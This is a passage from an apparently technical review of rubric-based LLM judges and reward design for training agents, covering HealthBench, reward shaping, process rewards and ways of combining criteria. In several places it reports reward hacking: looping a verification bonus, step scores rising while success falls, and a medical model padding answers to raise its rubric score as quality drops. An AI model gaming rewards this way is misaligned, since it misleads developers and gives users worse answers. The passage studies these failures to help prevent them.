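They also change many verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the two methods on medical conversations with up to ten yes/no criteria each. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict under both methods for 88.7% of the criteria, but every verdict matched in only 36% of the conversations. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, since repeated gradings by the same method agreed at least 98% of the time. Reordering the criteria could also reverse a verdict.

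These results don't show which method is more accurate, and experiments that compared judges with reference answers produced conflicting results. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could tell if an answer met specific requirements in the user's instructions. It reported balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements that were met and on those that weren't.

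| Judge | All criteria at once | One criterion per request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | 61.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasons first | 69.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1, verdict only | 63.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1, reasons first | 70.4% | 82.2% |

This test was likely to favour separate requests, because Pan and colleagues kept only the criteria on which four models had disagreed when they read the whole list at once. This selected cases where judging the whole list at once works badly. The gap may be smaller on ordinary criteria.

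Mikhailov and colleagues found no such advantage. Across 12 judges, asking about each criterion in a separate request lowered agreement with the human annotators by an average of 0.2 macro-F1 points when the judges gave only a verdict, and by 3.0 points when they also wrote reasons. The judges wrote reasons twice as long when they saw one criterion at a time, but these matched the human preferences less well.

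However, in this experiment one annotator marked all five criteria for each pair of answers. If a halo effect influenced the annotators, a judge with a similar overall impression would match them better than one that judged each criterion separately. The criteria were also broader than in Pan and colleagues' test. A separate request for each criterion prevents a judge from overlooking a requirement such as "use exactly three headings", which is easy to miss in a long list, but it helps less with a broad question such as "which answer is more natural?".

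When Feuer and colleagues had judges mark correctness, conciseness and style separately instead of in a single request, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. A developer who needs only a ranking might therefore accept marks from a single request, but one who wants to know what went wrong in a particular run has more reason to worry about the difference in scores.

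Separate requests also can't correct a bias that judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used both methods on nine sets of work that people had marked. On all seven sets with graded criteria, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human marks under both methods. Judging one criterion at a time multiplied the number of requests by the number of criteria, but the cost rose by much less.

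### Checklists and experts' overall ratings

Medical schools have compared narrow criteria with broad judgements for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, students move between stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. The examiner may tick off specific actions on a checklist or give global ratings of broad qualities such as organisation or technical skill, usually on a scale of several levels.

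Early studies favoured global ratings. Regehr and colleagues (1998) found that experts' global ratings were more consistent across exam stations than checklist scores, and better at distinguishing levels of training. Hodges and colleagues (1999) compared medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family doctors. The experienced doctors got the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores. One likely reason is that they needed fewer questions to reach a diagnosis, so they completed fewer checklist items.

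Later results are more mixed. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* again found the checklist the least reliable of the formats it compared. In about 140 assessments, the checklist score correlated at only 0.19 with a single global rating. A scale with nine separate competencies correlated at 0.85 with that rating, so scoring the competencies separately added little information to the overall mark.

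But *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found the checklist more reliable. In this study of 45 doctors performing heart ultrasound scans, both formats distinguished levels of expertise. The study suggests that its checklist may have done so well because the items had five levels instead of the usual two. All the doctors scanned the same healthy person, though, so the result may not apply to difficult cases.

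The medical evidence is a reason to avoid long lists of steps. An agent that solves a problem in an unexpectedly direct way can lose marks for skipping steps, as an experienced doctor can. The risk is smaller if the list contains only steps that even experts must take, such as the identity check.

The case for global ratings is harder to apply to agents because it depends on who gives the ratings. The examiners were clinicians who could recognise good practice, which an LLM judge may not be able to do. In Somasekharan and colleagues' test of scientific requests, judges agreed with a person far better when they counted specific problems than when they gave a broad impression.

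### How HealthBench builds a score

OpenAI's HealthBench uses a large rubric to test language models on 5,000 health conversations, which cover seven themes, such as emergencies. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries. The criteria fall under five headings: accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions.

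Each HealthBench criterion has a description and a number of points, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The points run from −10 to +10, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria are shared. Only 30 of those have distinct wording, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026).

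Suppose a parent asks about a child's fever, and the rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek emergency care | +10 | yes |
| Asks how old the child is | +5 | no |
| Uses plain language | +3 | yes |
| Recommends an unsafe dose | −8 | yes |

The answer earns 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 out of a possible 18 points, a score of 0.28. HealthBench's overall score is the average over all conversations.

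*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. This took 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary and a range from 2 to 48. About 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, and 30% described things to avoid. GPT-4.1 judged each criterion in a separate request.

Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't necessarily make it better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested whether HealthBench rubrics gave lower scores to answers containing invented content than to the original answers. Rubrics with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the number of criteria had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well the scores separated the two kinds of answer. Extra criteria helped at first, and then the benefit levelled off. The formula for correlated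 criteria would predict this, but a simpler explanation is that a rubric can't catch an invented fact if none of its criteria covers it.

### Overlapping and compound items

Some of the correlation between criteria comes from how people write them. Two items overlap if they add or subtract marks for the same quality. For example, if a developer adds "thanks the customer" and "avoids abrupt language" to the refund rubric, both overlap with its existing item for polite tone.

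| Run | Five items | Seven items |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, but no identity check | 4/5 = 0.80 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Rude, but everything else right | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The polite run comes out well ahead under the longer rubric, although nobody decided that politeness matters more than security. Tone now makes up three-sevenths of the score instead of one-fifth.

Overlap between criteria can be hard to see in a large rubric. One analysis in *Does the Citation Matter?* leaves out criteria about seeking medical care, which meant removing a shared criterion on emergency referral and every accuracy or completeness criterion with a phrase such as "see a doctor". After this, 247 of the summaries had no accuracy or completeness criteria left.

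*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has language models write rubrics from several points of view and removes items only if their wording is identical. It keeps similar items on the grounds that a quality may be important if several rubric writers mention it independently. That may be true, but repetition is a poor way to record importance, because giving one item more points has the same effect on the total and lets readers see how heavily it is weighted.

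A compound item tests two things at once, as in "the agent verifies the customer's identity and explains the result". If the agent does only one, a strict grader will fail the item and a lenient one may pass it. The developer also can't tell from a fail what to fix. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture, therefore requires each criterion to test exactly one thing and forbids overlap between criteria.

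Feuer and colleagues' rubric had both faults. Its correctness criterion covered factual accuracy, typing errors and whether the answer followed every instruction, including those about style, although style had its own criterion. It also included a note to judges, repeated under conciseness, that short answers typically score higher on correctness. The wording, rather than halo, may therefore explain some of the correlation between the judges' marks.

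Splitting an item isn't always an improvement. The item "Refunds $40 to the customer who bought the kettle" contains two conditions, but the shop gains nothing if the agent meets only one. With separate items for the amount and the recipient, an agent that sent $40 to a stranger would get half the marks.

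## Does a richer reward help an agent learn?

A richer reward helps most when an agent fails nearly all its runs, because a pass/fail reward then gives the training algorithm almost nothing to compare. Adding a single level between pass and fail can solve much of this problem. Agents that already succeed fairly often can learn well from pass/fail alone, and extra rewards can lead them away from the real goal. Rewards for individual steps have helped less consistently than finer scores for the outcome.

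### When every run gets the same reward

Suppose an agent succeeds on 5% of its runs at a task, and GRPO trains it on groups of eight runs. In about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), all eight runs fail and every advantage is zero. Another 28% contain exactly one success, which gets an advantage of +2.65, while each failure gets −0.38.

| Success rate | Groups of eight in which all rewards are the same |
|---|---|
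| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |

If an agent passes a task 5% of the time, running it 64 times per group instead of eight would cut the share of useless groups to 4%, but would take eight times as much compute. Developers can also choose tasks that the agent passes about half the time, but then it never practises the hardest ones.

Partial credit can break the ties without extra runs. Suppose 5% of runs succeed, 45% get halfway and 50% achieve nothing. If getting halfway earns 0.5, all eight rewards are the same in only 0.05⁸ + 0.45⁸ + 0.50⁸ = 0.6% of groups. But 66% of groups still contain no success. From those groups the agent can only learn to get halfway, which is useful only if it makes full success more likely later.

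The effect is smaller in practice, but still large. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-service agent on groups of six runs. On average, pass/fail rewards differed within 65% of groups, and graded rewards within 90%.

Pass/fail training can fail completely if the agent almost never succeeds by chance. Clay and colleagues tested this kind of training on a task that required models to produce an exact film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B started with a 0.5% chance of success, and training raised this only to 10%. A copy that had first practised the quotation started at 14% and reached 98.7%. The larger Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation before or after training.

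With a graded reward based on how many edits the text needed, the unpractised Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. The practised copy, however, produced fewer exact matches with this reward than with pass/fail. Clay and colleagues think the graded reward gave too little incentive to get the last few words right.

### How much information a run provides

A pass/fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the run. A written example carries information in every word, because a model learning from it predicts each word and then sees the correct one. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that written examples carry about 1,000 times as much information per word as pass/fail results when runs are thousands of words long.

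The company's researchers tested this idea indirectly by leaving the original model unchanged and training only a small add-on, which left very little room to store what was learned. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on had 3 million adjustable numbers, and it learned as well as a model in which every number could change. The result fits the argument, although it doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed.

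A binary score can also supply less than one bit per run. At a 5% success rate, 32 attempts supply about 9 bits in total. Finer scores raise the limit only modestly, since even an LLM judge's mark out of 100 carries about 3 bits.

These figures make it surprising that pass/fail training works at all. It probably works because the few bits in a pass or fail concern only the result that the developer wants. The transcript of a well-handled refund contains far more information, but most of it concerns phrasing, greetings and other details that have little to do with whether the customer got the right refund. The number of bits in a reward limits how much an agent can learn from it, but doesn't show how useful that learning is.

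This explanation assumes that the model already has most of the abilities it needs. A pretrained model can write polite messages and call tools, so it may need only a small change to combine these abilities reliably. Clay and colleagues' results fit this view, since pass/fail training made occasional successes routine but couldn't teach the model to write a quotation it had never written.

Learning also depends on the reward measuring the right thing. On τ-bench's impossible requests, an agent that does nothing passes, so a pass/fail reward would reinforce doing nothing. A richer reward can make this problem worse if its extra information is about something other than success.

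### Bonuses that leave the goal unchanged

Reward shaping adds bonuses along the way, so an agent gets some reward before it first succeeds. A badly designed bonus can earn the agent more than completing the task. If verifying the customer's identity earns 0.3 every time and a correct refund earns 1, an agent that verifies the same customer ten times collects 3 points without refunding anything.

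Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The developer assigns each state of the task a number Φ, called its potential, which says how promising that state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. The agent gains by moving to a better state and loses by moving back.

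Over a run of T steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They cancel, and the total bonus is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

If the potential of every final state is zero, the extra reward adds up to −Φ(starting state), whatever the agent does. Every run from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

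With γ = 1, the refund task could have a potential of 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has verified the customer, 0.6 once it has also found the order, and 0 at the end. The agent then earns +0.3, +0.3 and −0.6 for the three steps of a normal run. It earns nothing for verifying the customer again, because the state doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to ride a simulated bicycle. It earned rewards for moving towards a goal but lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start. With a bonus based on potential, the agent would have lost the points it gained on each approach when it rode away again.

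This kind of shaping has no effect on basic GRPO, which uses one total reward per run. The bonuses add the same constant to every run in the group, and subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it.

They do matter in an algorithm that credits each step with the total reward from that step onwards. Suppose an agent verifies the customer, finds the order and then refunds the wrong amount, earning a final reward of 0. With the potentials above, its three steps get 0, −0.3 and −0.6, so the wrong refund gets the largest penalty.

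### A bonus for asking useful questions

Bonuses that change the goal can still help, but their size then matters. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical model, MedGemma-4B, on simulated patients. The agent asks about one finding at a time and then chooses an action. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's true condition, minus 0.03 for each question asked. For example, an action with a value of 0.90 chosen after three questions gives a reward of 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81.

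Murphy and Saenz compared this reward with one that added a bonus for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. They tested every agent without the bonus. The table shows the results for patients with acute chest or abdominal symptoms, averaged over three training runs for each reward.

| Training | Average value | Moderate-risk cases solved | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
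| None | 0.251 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Outcome only | 0.285 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Outcome and bonus | 0.313 | 67% | 2.1 |

A case counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts earned within 0.03 of the best possible strategy's reward. That strategy asks about 3.9 questions, so the agent stopped too early even with the bonus. The two trained agents' average values overlap across training runs, but the gap between the agents on the 35 moderate-risk cases is more convincing. The test set had only two high-risk cases, too few to tell which reward is safer.

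The outcome-only reward in this experiment is already a scalar with many levels. Murphy and Saenz added the bonus to the run's total before GRPO calculated the advantages, so the questions didn't receive separate rewards. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a criterion, not of crediting each step separately.

Murphy and Saenz adapted their bonus from potential-based shaping but don't claim that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The total bonus is λ × (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end), where λ sets its size. An agent that learns more about the patient gets a larger bonus. If the bonus were taken back at the end, as potential-based shaping requires, it would cancel out in GRPO and the agent would learn nothing from it.

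In another task, choosing a dose of blood thinner, a useful question reduced uncertainty by about 0.33 nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With λ = 0.2, such a question adds 0.066 to the reward and the penalty for asking subtracts 0.03, so the agent gains by asking even if the answer can't change the decision. With λ = 0.03, the question adds only 0.01, so the agent still has a reason to skip it.

| λ | Questions asked | Average value |
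|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome only) | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The best strategy asks roughly three questions. The bonus that brought the agent closest to this number still gave a lower average value than no bonus. Asking questions helped less in this task, where the best strategy beat the best fixed action by only 0.075, compared with 0.161 for acute symptoms. Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences in value may be due to chance.

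In a task about repeat prescriptions, the bonus also failed to keep the model questioning patients carefully, which it had learned to do from examples before reinforcement learning began. Average value rose with or without the bonus, because the easiest way to raise it was to ask fewer questions. On the seven high-risk cases, however, value fell from 0.195 to 0.043 with the bonus and to 0.032 without it.

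### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward scores the steps of a run, either in addition to its result or instead of it. Much of the early work was on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome feedback in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues used human labels for individual reasoning steps in 2023. Wang and colleagues generated step labels automatically in 2024.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper describes trying process rewards and then going back to checking final answers. It reports that steps were hard to define and to check for correctness, and warns that a learned grader of steps invites reward hacking.

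Process rewards can work very well when the right steps are already known. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one problem from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The model solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% after pass/fail training. Rewarding it for reaching any of five known parts of the solution raised this to 92.2%, and some of its solutions combined the steps in new ways.

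That is close to an ideal case, because the judge had the solution to the only problem in the training set. Even there, partial credit didn't always lead to success. Clay and colleagues had trained another copy of the model to avoid the correct answer. With step rewards, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

Agent tasks rarely come with a list of correct steps, so developers often train a grader, a model that estimates how much each step contributed. In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one for WebShop, a simulated shopping site where an agent has to find and buy a suitable product. The grader's step scores added up to roughly the run's final reward. When the researchers trained an agent on the step scores alone, its success rate rose at first and later fell, while the step scores kept climbing.

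Liu and colleagues got better results by using the step scores only to find new ways of doing the task. In their method, a copy of the agent trains briefly on the step scores and attempts some tasks. The algorithm then grades those attempts by outcome instead and mixes the best into the main agent's training data, so the main agent never trains on the step scores.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B agent on WebShop | Success rate |
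|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 65.1% |
| Copy trained on outcomes | 64.1% |
| Copy trained on step scores | 70.6% |

The method needs extra runs and updates for the copy, but extra computing alone doesn't explain the gain, since a copy trained on outcomes didn't help. The step scores seem to have led the copy to successful runs that the main agent would have missed. Still, success rates varied by 4 to 6 points between the three training runs of each version. The average gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which Liu and colleagues suggest could already find varied solutions by itself.

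### Graded rewards and step credit on a retail benchmark

Zhou and colleagues tested finer outcome scores and step credit in the same experiment. They used retail tasks from τ²-bench in which the agent has to change a shop's database, for instance by exchanging an item. Before training, Qwen3-14B attempted eight tasks six times each. They then trained several copies of the model on these same runs, changing only the reward or how the algorithm spread it over each run.

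Each copy then made four attempts at each of 19 other tasks. The scores below are the average share of the required database changes that the agent got right. The experiment used five random seeds (four for the version with random turns), each with a fresh set of runs.

| Training reward | Score | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.522 | – |
| Pass/fail | 0.484 | −0.038 |
| Graded | 0.563 | +0.041 |
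| Three levels (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.560 | +0.038 |
| Graded, with credit only for turns that made progress | 0.510 | −0.012 |
| Graded, with credit for random turns | 0.513 | −0.016 |

This main comparison covers a single policy update, whereas training often involves hundreds or thousands.

The graded reward beat pass/fail by 0.079, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.009 to 0.149. It was ahead in four of the five seeds. A reward with three levels kept 96% of the advantage, which suggests that the gain came from breaking ties between failed runs rather than from fine distinctions.

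Training on the graded reward gives an advantage on this score, because the reward and the score both measure progress in the database. But it also led by 5.2 points on τ²-bench's own pass/fail test, where pass/fail training should have had the advantage.

The evidence that pass/fail training made the agent worse is much weaker. On τ²-bench's own test, the untrained model passed 36.7% of runs and the model with pass/fail training about 35.1%, a difference of roughly six runs in 400.

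Repeating a test could also change the results by as much as the effect itself. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of the models trained on the graded reward, the models' scores changed by between −0.04 and +0.16. For the main comparison, they tested all versions in the same session, which cancels disturbances that affect every version alike but doesn't remove the chance variation in each version's runs.

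One update also can't show which reward is better over a full training run. In Clay and colleagues' quotation task, Qwen2-7B made little progress during the first 40 steps of pass/fail training but eventually reached 99.9%. The WebShop agent trained on step scores improved early and then got worse.

Giving credit only to turns that visibly made progress removed the benefit of the graded reward. A successful run needed five to eight tool calls, such as looking up the customer, the order and the replacement product before making the exchange. Lookups don't change the database, so in 98% of runs all the visible progress happened on the one turn when the agent wrote to it. The earlier calls got no credit, although the exchange was impossible without them.

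Giving the same credit to random turns was about equally harmful. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the harm came from concentrating the credit, not from choosing the wrong turns. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two versions, −0.07 to +0.10, is too wide to show that the choice of turns is unimportant.

Larger experiments on BFCL V3, another test of tool use, support the conclusion about concentration. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained the agent ToolACE-2-8B with 20 random seeds and kept the total credit for each run fixed. They compared each version with one that spread the credit over every turn.

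| Where the credit went | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| One turn | −4.8 points |
| About three turns that the checker could verify | −1.7 points |
| All tool calls, usually five or six | +1.0 point |

Only the loss from using one turn was statistically clear. These experiments also covered a single update.

Crediting each turn with all the progress that came after it gives the lookups some credit for the exchange. In a smaller test with five seeds, this also worked about as well as spreading the credit evenly.

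Targeted credit for individual steps might be worthwhile if a checker could verify most of the necessary steps. In Zhou and colleagues' simplified simulation, targeted credit beat even credit only when the checker could verify at least about 81% of those steps. They estimate that the share it could verify is about 15% for τ²-bench and 40% for BFCL V3. The 81% threshold may not apply to real agents, because giving Qwen3-8B's checker extra information about the correct steps didn't improve targeted credit.

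A graded reward didn't help every agent. Zhou and colleagues found no difference between the rewards for Qwen3-4B, which completed the necessary chain of calls in only 24% of runs, compared with about 70% for the 14B model. An agent can't learn much from partial credit if its failed runs all fail in the same way.

### Learning from written feedback

A failed program often produces an error message that contains much more information than its score. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that uses such messages in training. The model attempts a problem several times and receives feedback, such as "division by zero" with a line number. It then rereads each attempt alongside the feedback and, if there is one, a successful attempt at the same problem. Training makes the model more likely to write, without this extra information,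 what it would have written with it.

For each token, a word or part of a word, the advantage is

ln(probability with feedback / probability without feedback)

Suppose a user asks for the numbers up to n, the model's code includes n itself, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the feedback lowers the probability of the "+" in "n + 1" from 0.6 to 0.15, its advantage is ln(0.15/0.6) = −1.39. Parts of the code that the feedback doesn't affect get an advantage near zero. GRPO would give every part of the failed attempt the same negative advantage.

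Hübotter and colleagues compared GRPO and SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 41.2% with GRPO and to 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final result with only a quarter as many attempts. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them. Because the model was trained and scored on the same problems, these figures don't show how well it would do on new ones.

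The error messages were only part of the reason for the gain. Hübotter and colleagues varied the feedback in shorter training runs.

| What the model saw when rereading | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| A successful attempt from the group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus its own original attempt as context | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO's 41.2%, although GRPO trained for longer. They did help when the model could also see a solution. Adding the model's own failed attempt to the context made it less likely to try something different. In a separate test, SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged into one number per attempt, so some of the benefit came from the content of the feedback rather than from separate credit for each token.

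Written feedback can also help before the first success, when pass/fail rewards are all zero. Hübotter and colleagues selected nine very hard problems that at least one of their methods had solved. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of trials, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model and 35.6% for keeping the feedback in the conversation without training on it.

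SDPO depends on the model's ability to understand its own mistakes, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B model. The version of the model that rereads the attempts also has to change slowly or stay fixed. When it changed as fast as the model being trained, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down.

The results were less consistent on science questions and simple tool use, where the model got no written feedback and learned only from successful attempts in the same group. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, but GRPO was ahead in three of the ten comparisons, including a tool-use test in which the model only had to choose the correct call. Hübotter and colleagues haven't tested SDPO on long agent runs, where an error message may appear many steps after the mistake that caused it.

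## How should several criteria be combined?

A weighted sum lets an agent offset a serious failure with several small successes, and an agent trained on the sum can learn to do this. Making some criteria mandatory, or counting them only in groups, limits this offsetting. But strict rules can give an agent less to learn from, because a run that narrowly fails may get no reward. In the most direct experiment so far, which trained a model on medical questions, alternatives to a plain sum reduced the harm the sum caused, but none removed it.

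### Six rules applied to the refund task

Suppose the refund rubric gives 3 points each for verifying the customer's identity and refunding the correct amount, and 1 point each for the explanation, the tone and the case log. Run A skips the identity check but does everything else. Run B verifies the customer and refunds the right amount, but is rude, explains nothing and doesn't log the case. Run C does everything except log the case.

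A developer could combine the marks in several ways:

- A weighted sum adds the points for the criteria a run meets and divides by the total available.
- An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 to a run that meets every criterion and 0 to any other.
- A gate gives 0 to a run that fails any required criterion, and the weighted sum to the rest.
- Grouping awards a group's points only if the run meets every criterion in it.
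- For a holistic mark, a judge reads the whole rubric and gives the run a single mark.
- Dominance doesn't combine the marks at all. One run beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

| Rule | A: no identity check | B: check and refund only | C: no case log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 6/9 = 0.67 | 6/9 = 0.67 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
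| Gate (identity and amount required) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Groups: identity and amount; explanation and tone; log | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Groups: identity, amount and log; explanation and tone | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

The gate and the first grouping distinguish the possible payment to a stranger from the rude but safe refund, but the weighted sum doesn't. The second grouping puts the log with the identity check and the amount, which is enough to rank A above B and level with C.

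A holistic mark depends on the judge. If the rubric describes the identity check as essential, the judge will probably prefer B to A, but the developer can't calculate by how much. Under dominance, C beats B, but A can't be compared with either because only A logged the case.

A larger weight would separate A from B here. If the identity check is worth 4 points, A gets 6/10 and B gets 7/10. But if the developer later adds two one-point items, such as thanking the customer and giving a reference number, and only A satisfies them, A gets 8/12 and B gets 7/12. The identity check has to be worth more than all the minor items together, so its weight must increase whenever minor items are added, while a gate needs no such adjustment.

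*Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking tasks, uses a gate. An agent's score is the weighted fraction of the criteria it meets, but failing any mandatory criterion reduces it to zero. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a slightly softer gate to train a model that answers questions about images. An answer gets 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks, but it also changed how the grader worked, so the gain can't be credited to the gate.

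Some criteria make sense only if the run meets another one first. For example, if an agent tells the customer "I have refunded your $40" without issuing the refund, a summed score may still give it credit for explaining the refund. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes building a graph of these dependencies for each rubric, so that credit for one criterion depends on the evidence for the others. A developer can get part of the same effect by grouping the explanation with the refund.

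### Equal weights don't give equal influence

A criterion's influence on a summed score also depends on how much higher the judge marks answers that meet it, on average, than answers that don't. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the criterion's gain, and multiplies it by the assigned weight to get the criterion's effective weight.

Suppose a judge scores identity checks hesitantly, averaging 0.6 when the agent made one and 0.4 when it didn't, but gives 0.9 for tone to polite runs and 0.1 to rude ones. If the developer gives identity checks a weight of 3 and tone a weight of 1, their effective weights are 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 and 1 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.8. Tone then affects the combined score more than identity checks do, although the developer gave it a third of the weight.

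Rescaling the marks so that every criterion has the same gain can make the judge's rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B as the judge, using the true answers to calculate each gain. The share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A small gain often means that the judge is unsure, and rescaling magnifies its errors along with its correct distinctions, so in the example above it would multiply every error about identity by five.

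They had more success when they capped how far any one criterion could separate two answers. But they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer met, which treats all criteria as equally important. So the result doesn't show that a cap would stop many minor criteria from outweighing an essential one.

Yazdani and colleagues replace assigned points with weights based on how sharply each verdict separates better runs from worse ones. They estimate this with a statistical model that psychologists use for exam questions. On hard medical and science criteria, the method gained 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO. It assumes that all the criteria reflect one underlying quality, which is doubtful for the refund task because an agent can be excellent with customers but careless about security.

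### A sum or a single mark

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on both a weighted sum and a holistic mark. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, based on a reference answer. It also labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. GPT-4o-mini then judged each item separately, and the reward was

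r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. Pitfalls had positive wording, such as "avoids misinformation", so an answer earned the points by avoiding the mistake.

These weights allow a lot of compensation, because two important items outweigh an essential one. If identity and amount are essential, the explanation and the log are important, and tone is optional, run A gets 2.7/3.7 = 0.73 and run B gets 2.0/3.7 = 0.54.

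For the holistic mark, the same judge saw the whole rubric with its labels and rated the answer from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-7B did best overall when trained on this mark. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune, and they leave the choice to the developer.

The rubric made a large difference to the holistic mark. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, a model trained on marks from 1 to 10 scored 23.9% when the judge had no rubric, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer instead, and 35.9% when the judge had a rubric written from the reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases. But models trained with rubrics also did better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where such biases matter much less.

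### When a higher score means a worse answer

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changed only how the reward combined a fixed set of criteria. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured the result in two ways on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which were not used in training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

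Training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Two LLM judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric and preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

A sum gives the same credit for an easy criterion as for a hard one of equal weight. For example, a model can easily add a reminder to drink fluids, but deciding correctly whether a child needs emergency care takes medical reasoning that it may not have.

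The researchers saw this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could raise its reward by dropping the key advice and mentioning another medical term.

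The table shows what happened when the reward combined the criteria differently. Each trained result is an average over three training runs.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one holistic mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
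| ProRubric with only one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

In ProRubric, the paper's own method, a language model divides each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what the patient should do next. It rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the whole group. The judge gives one verdict per group, and the reward is the weighted sum of those verdicts.

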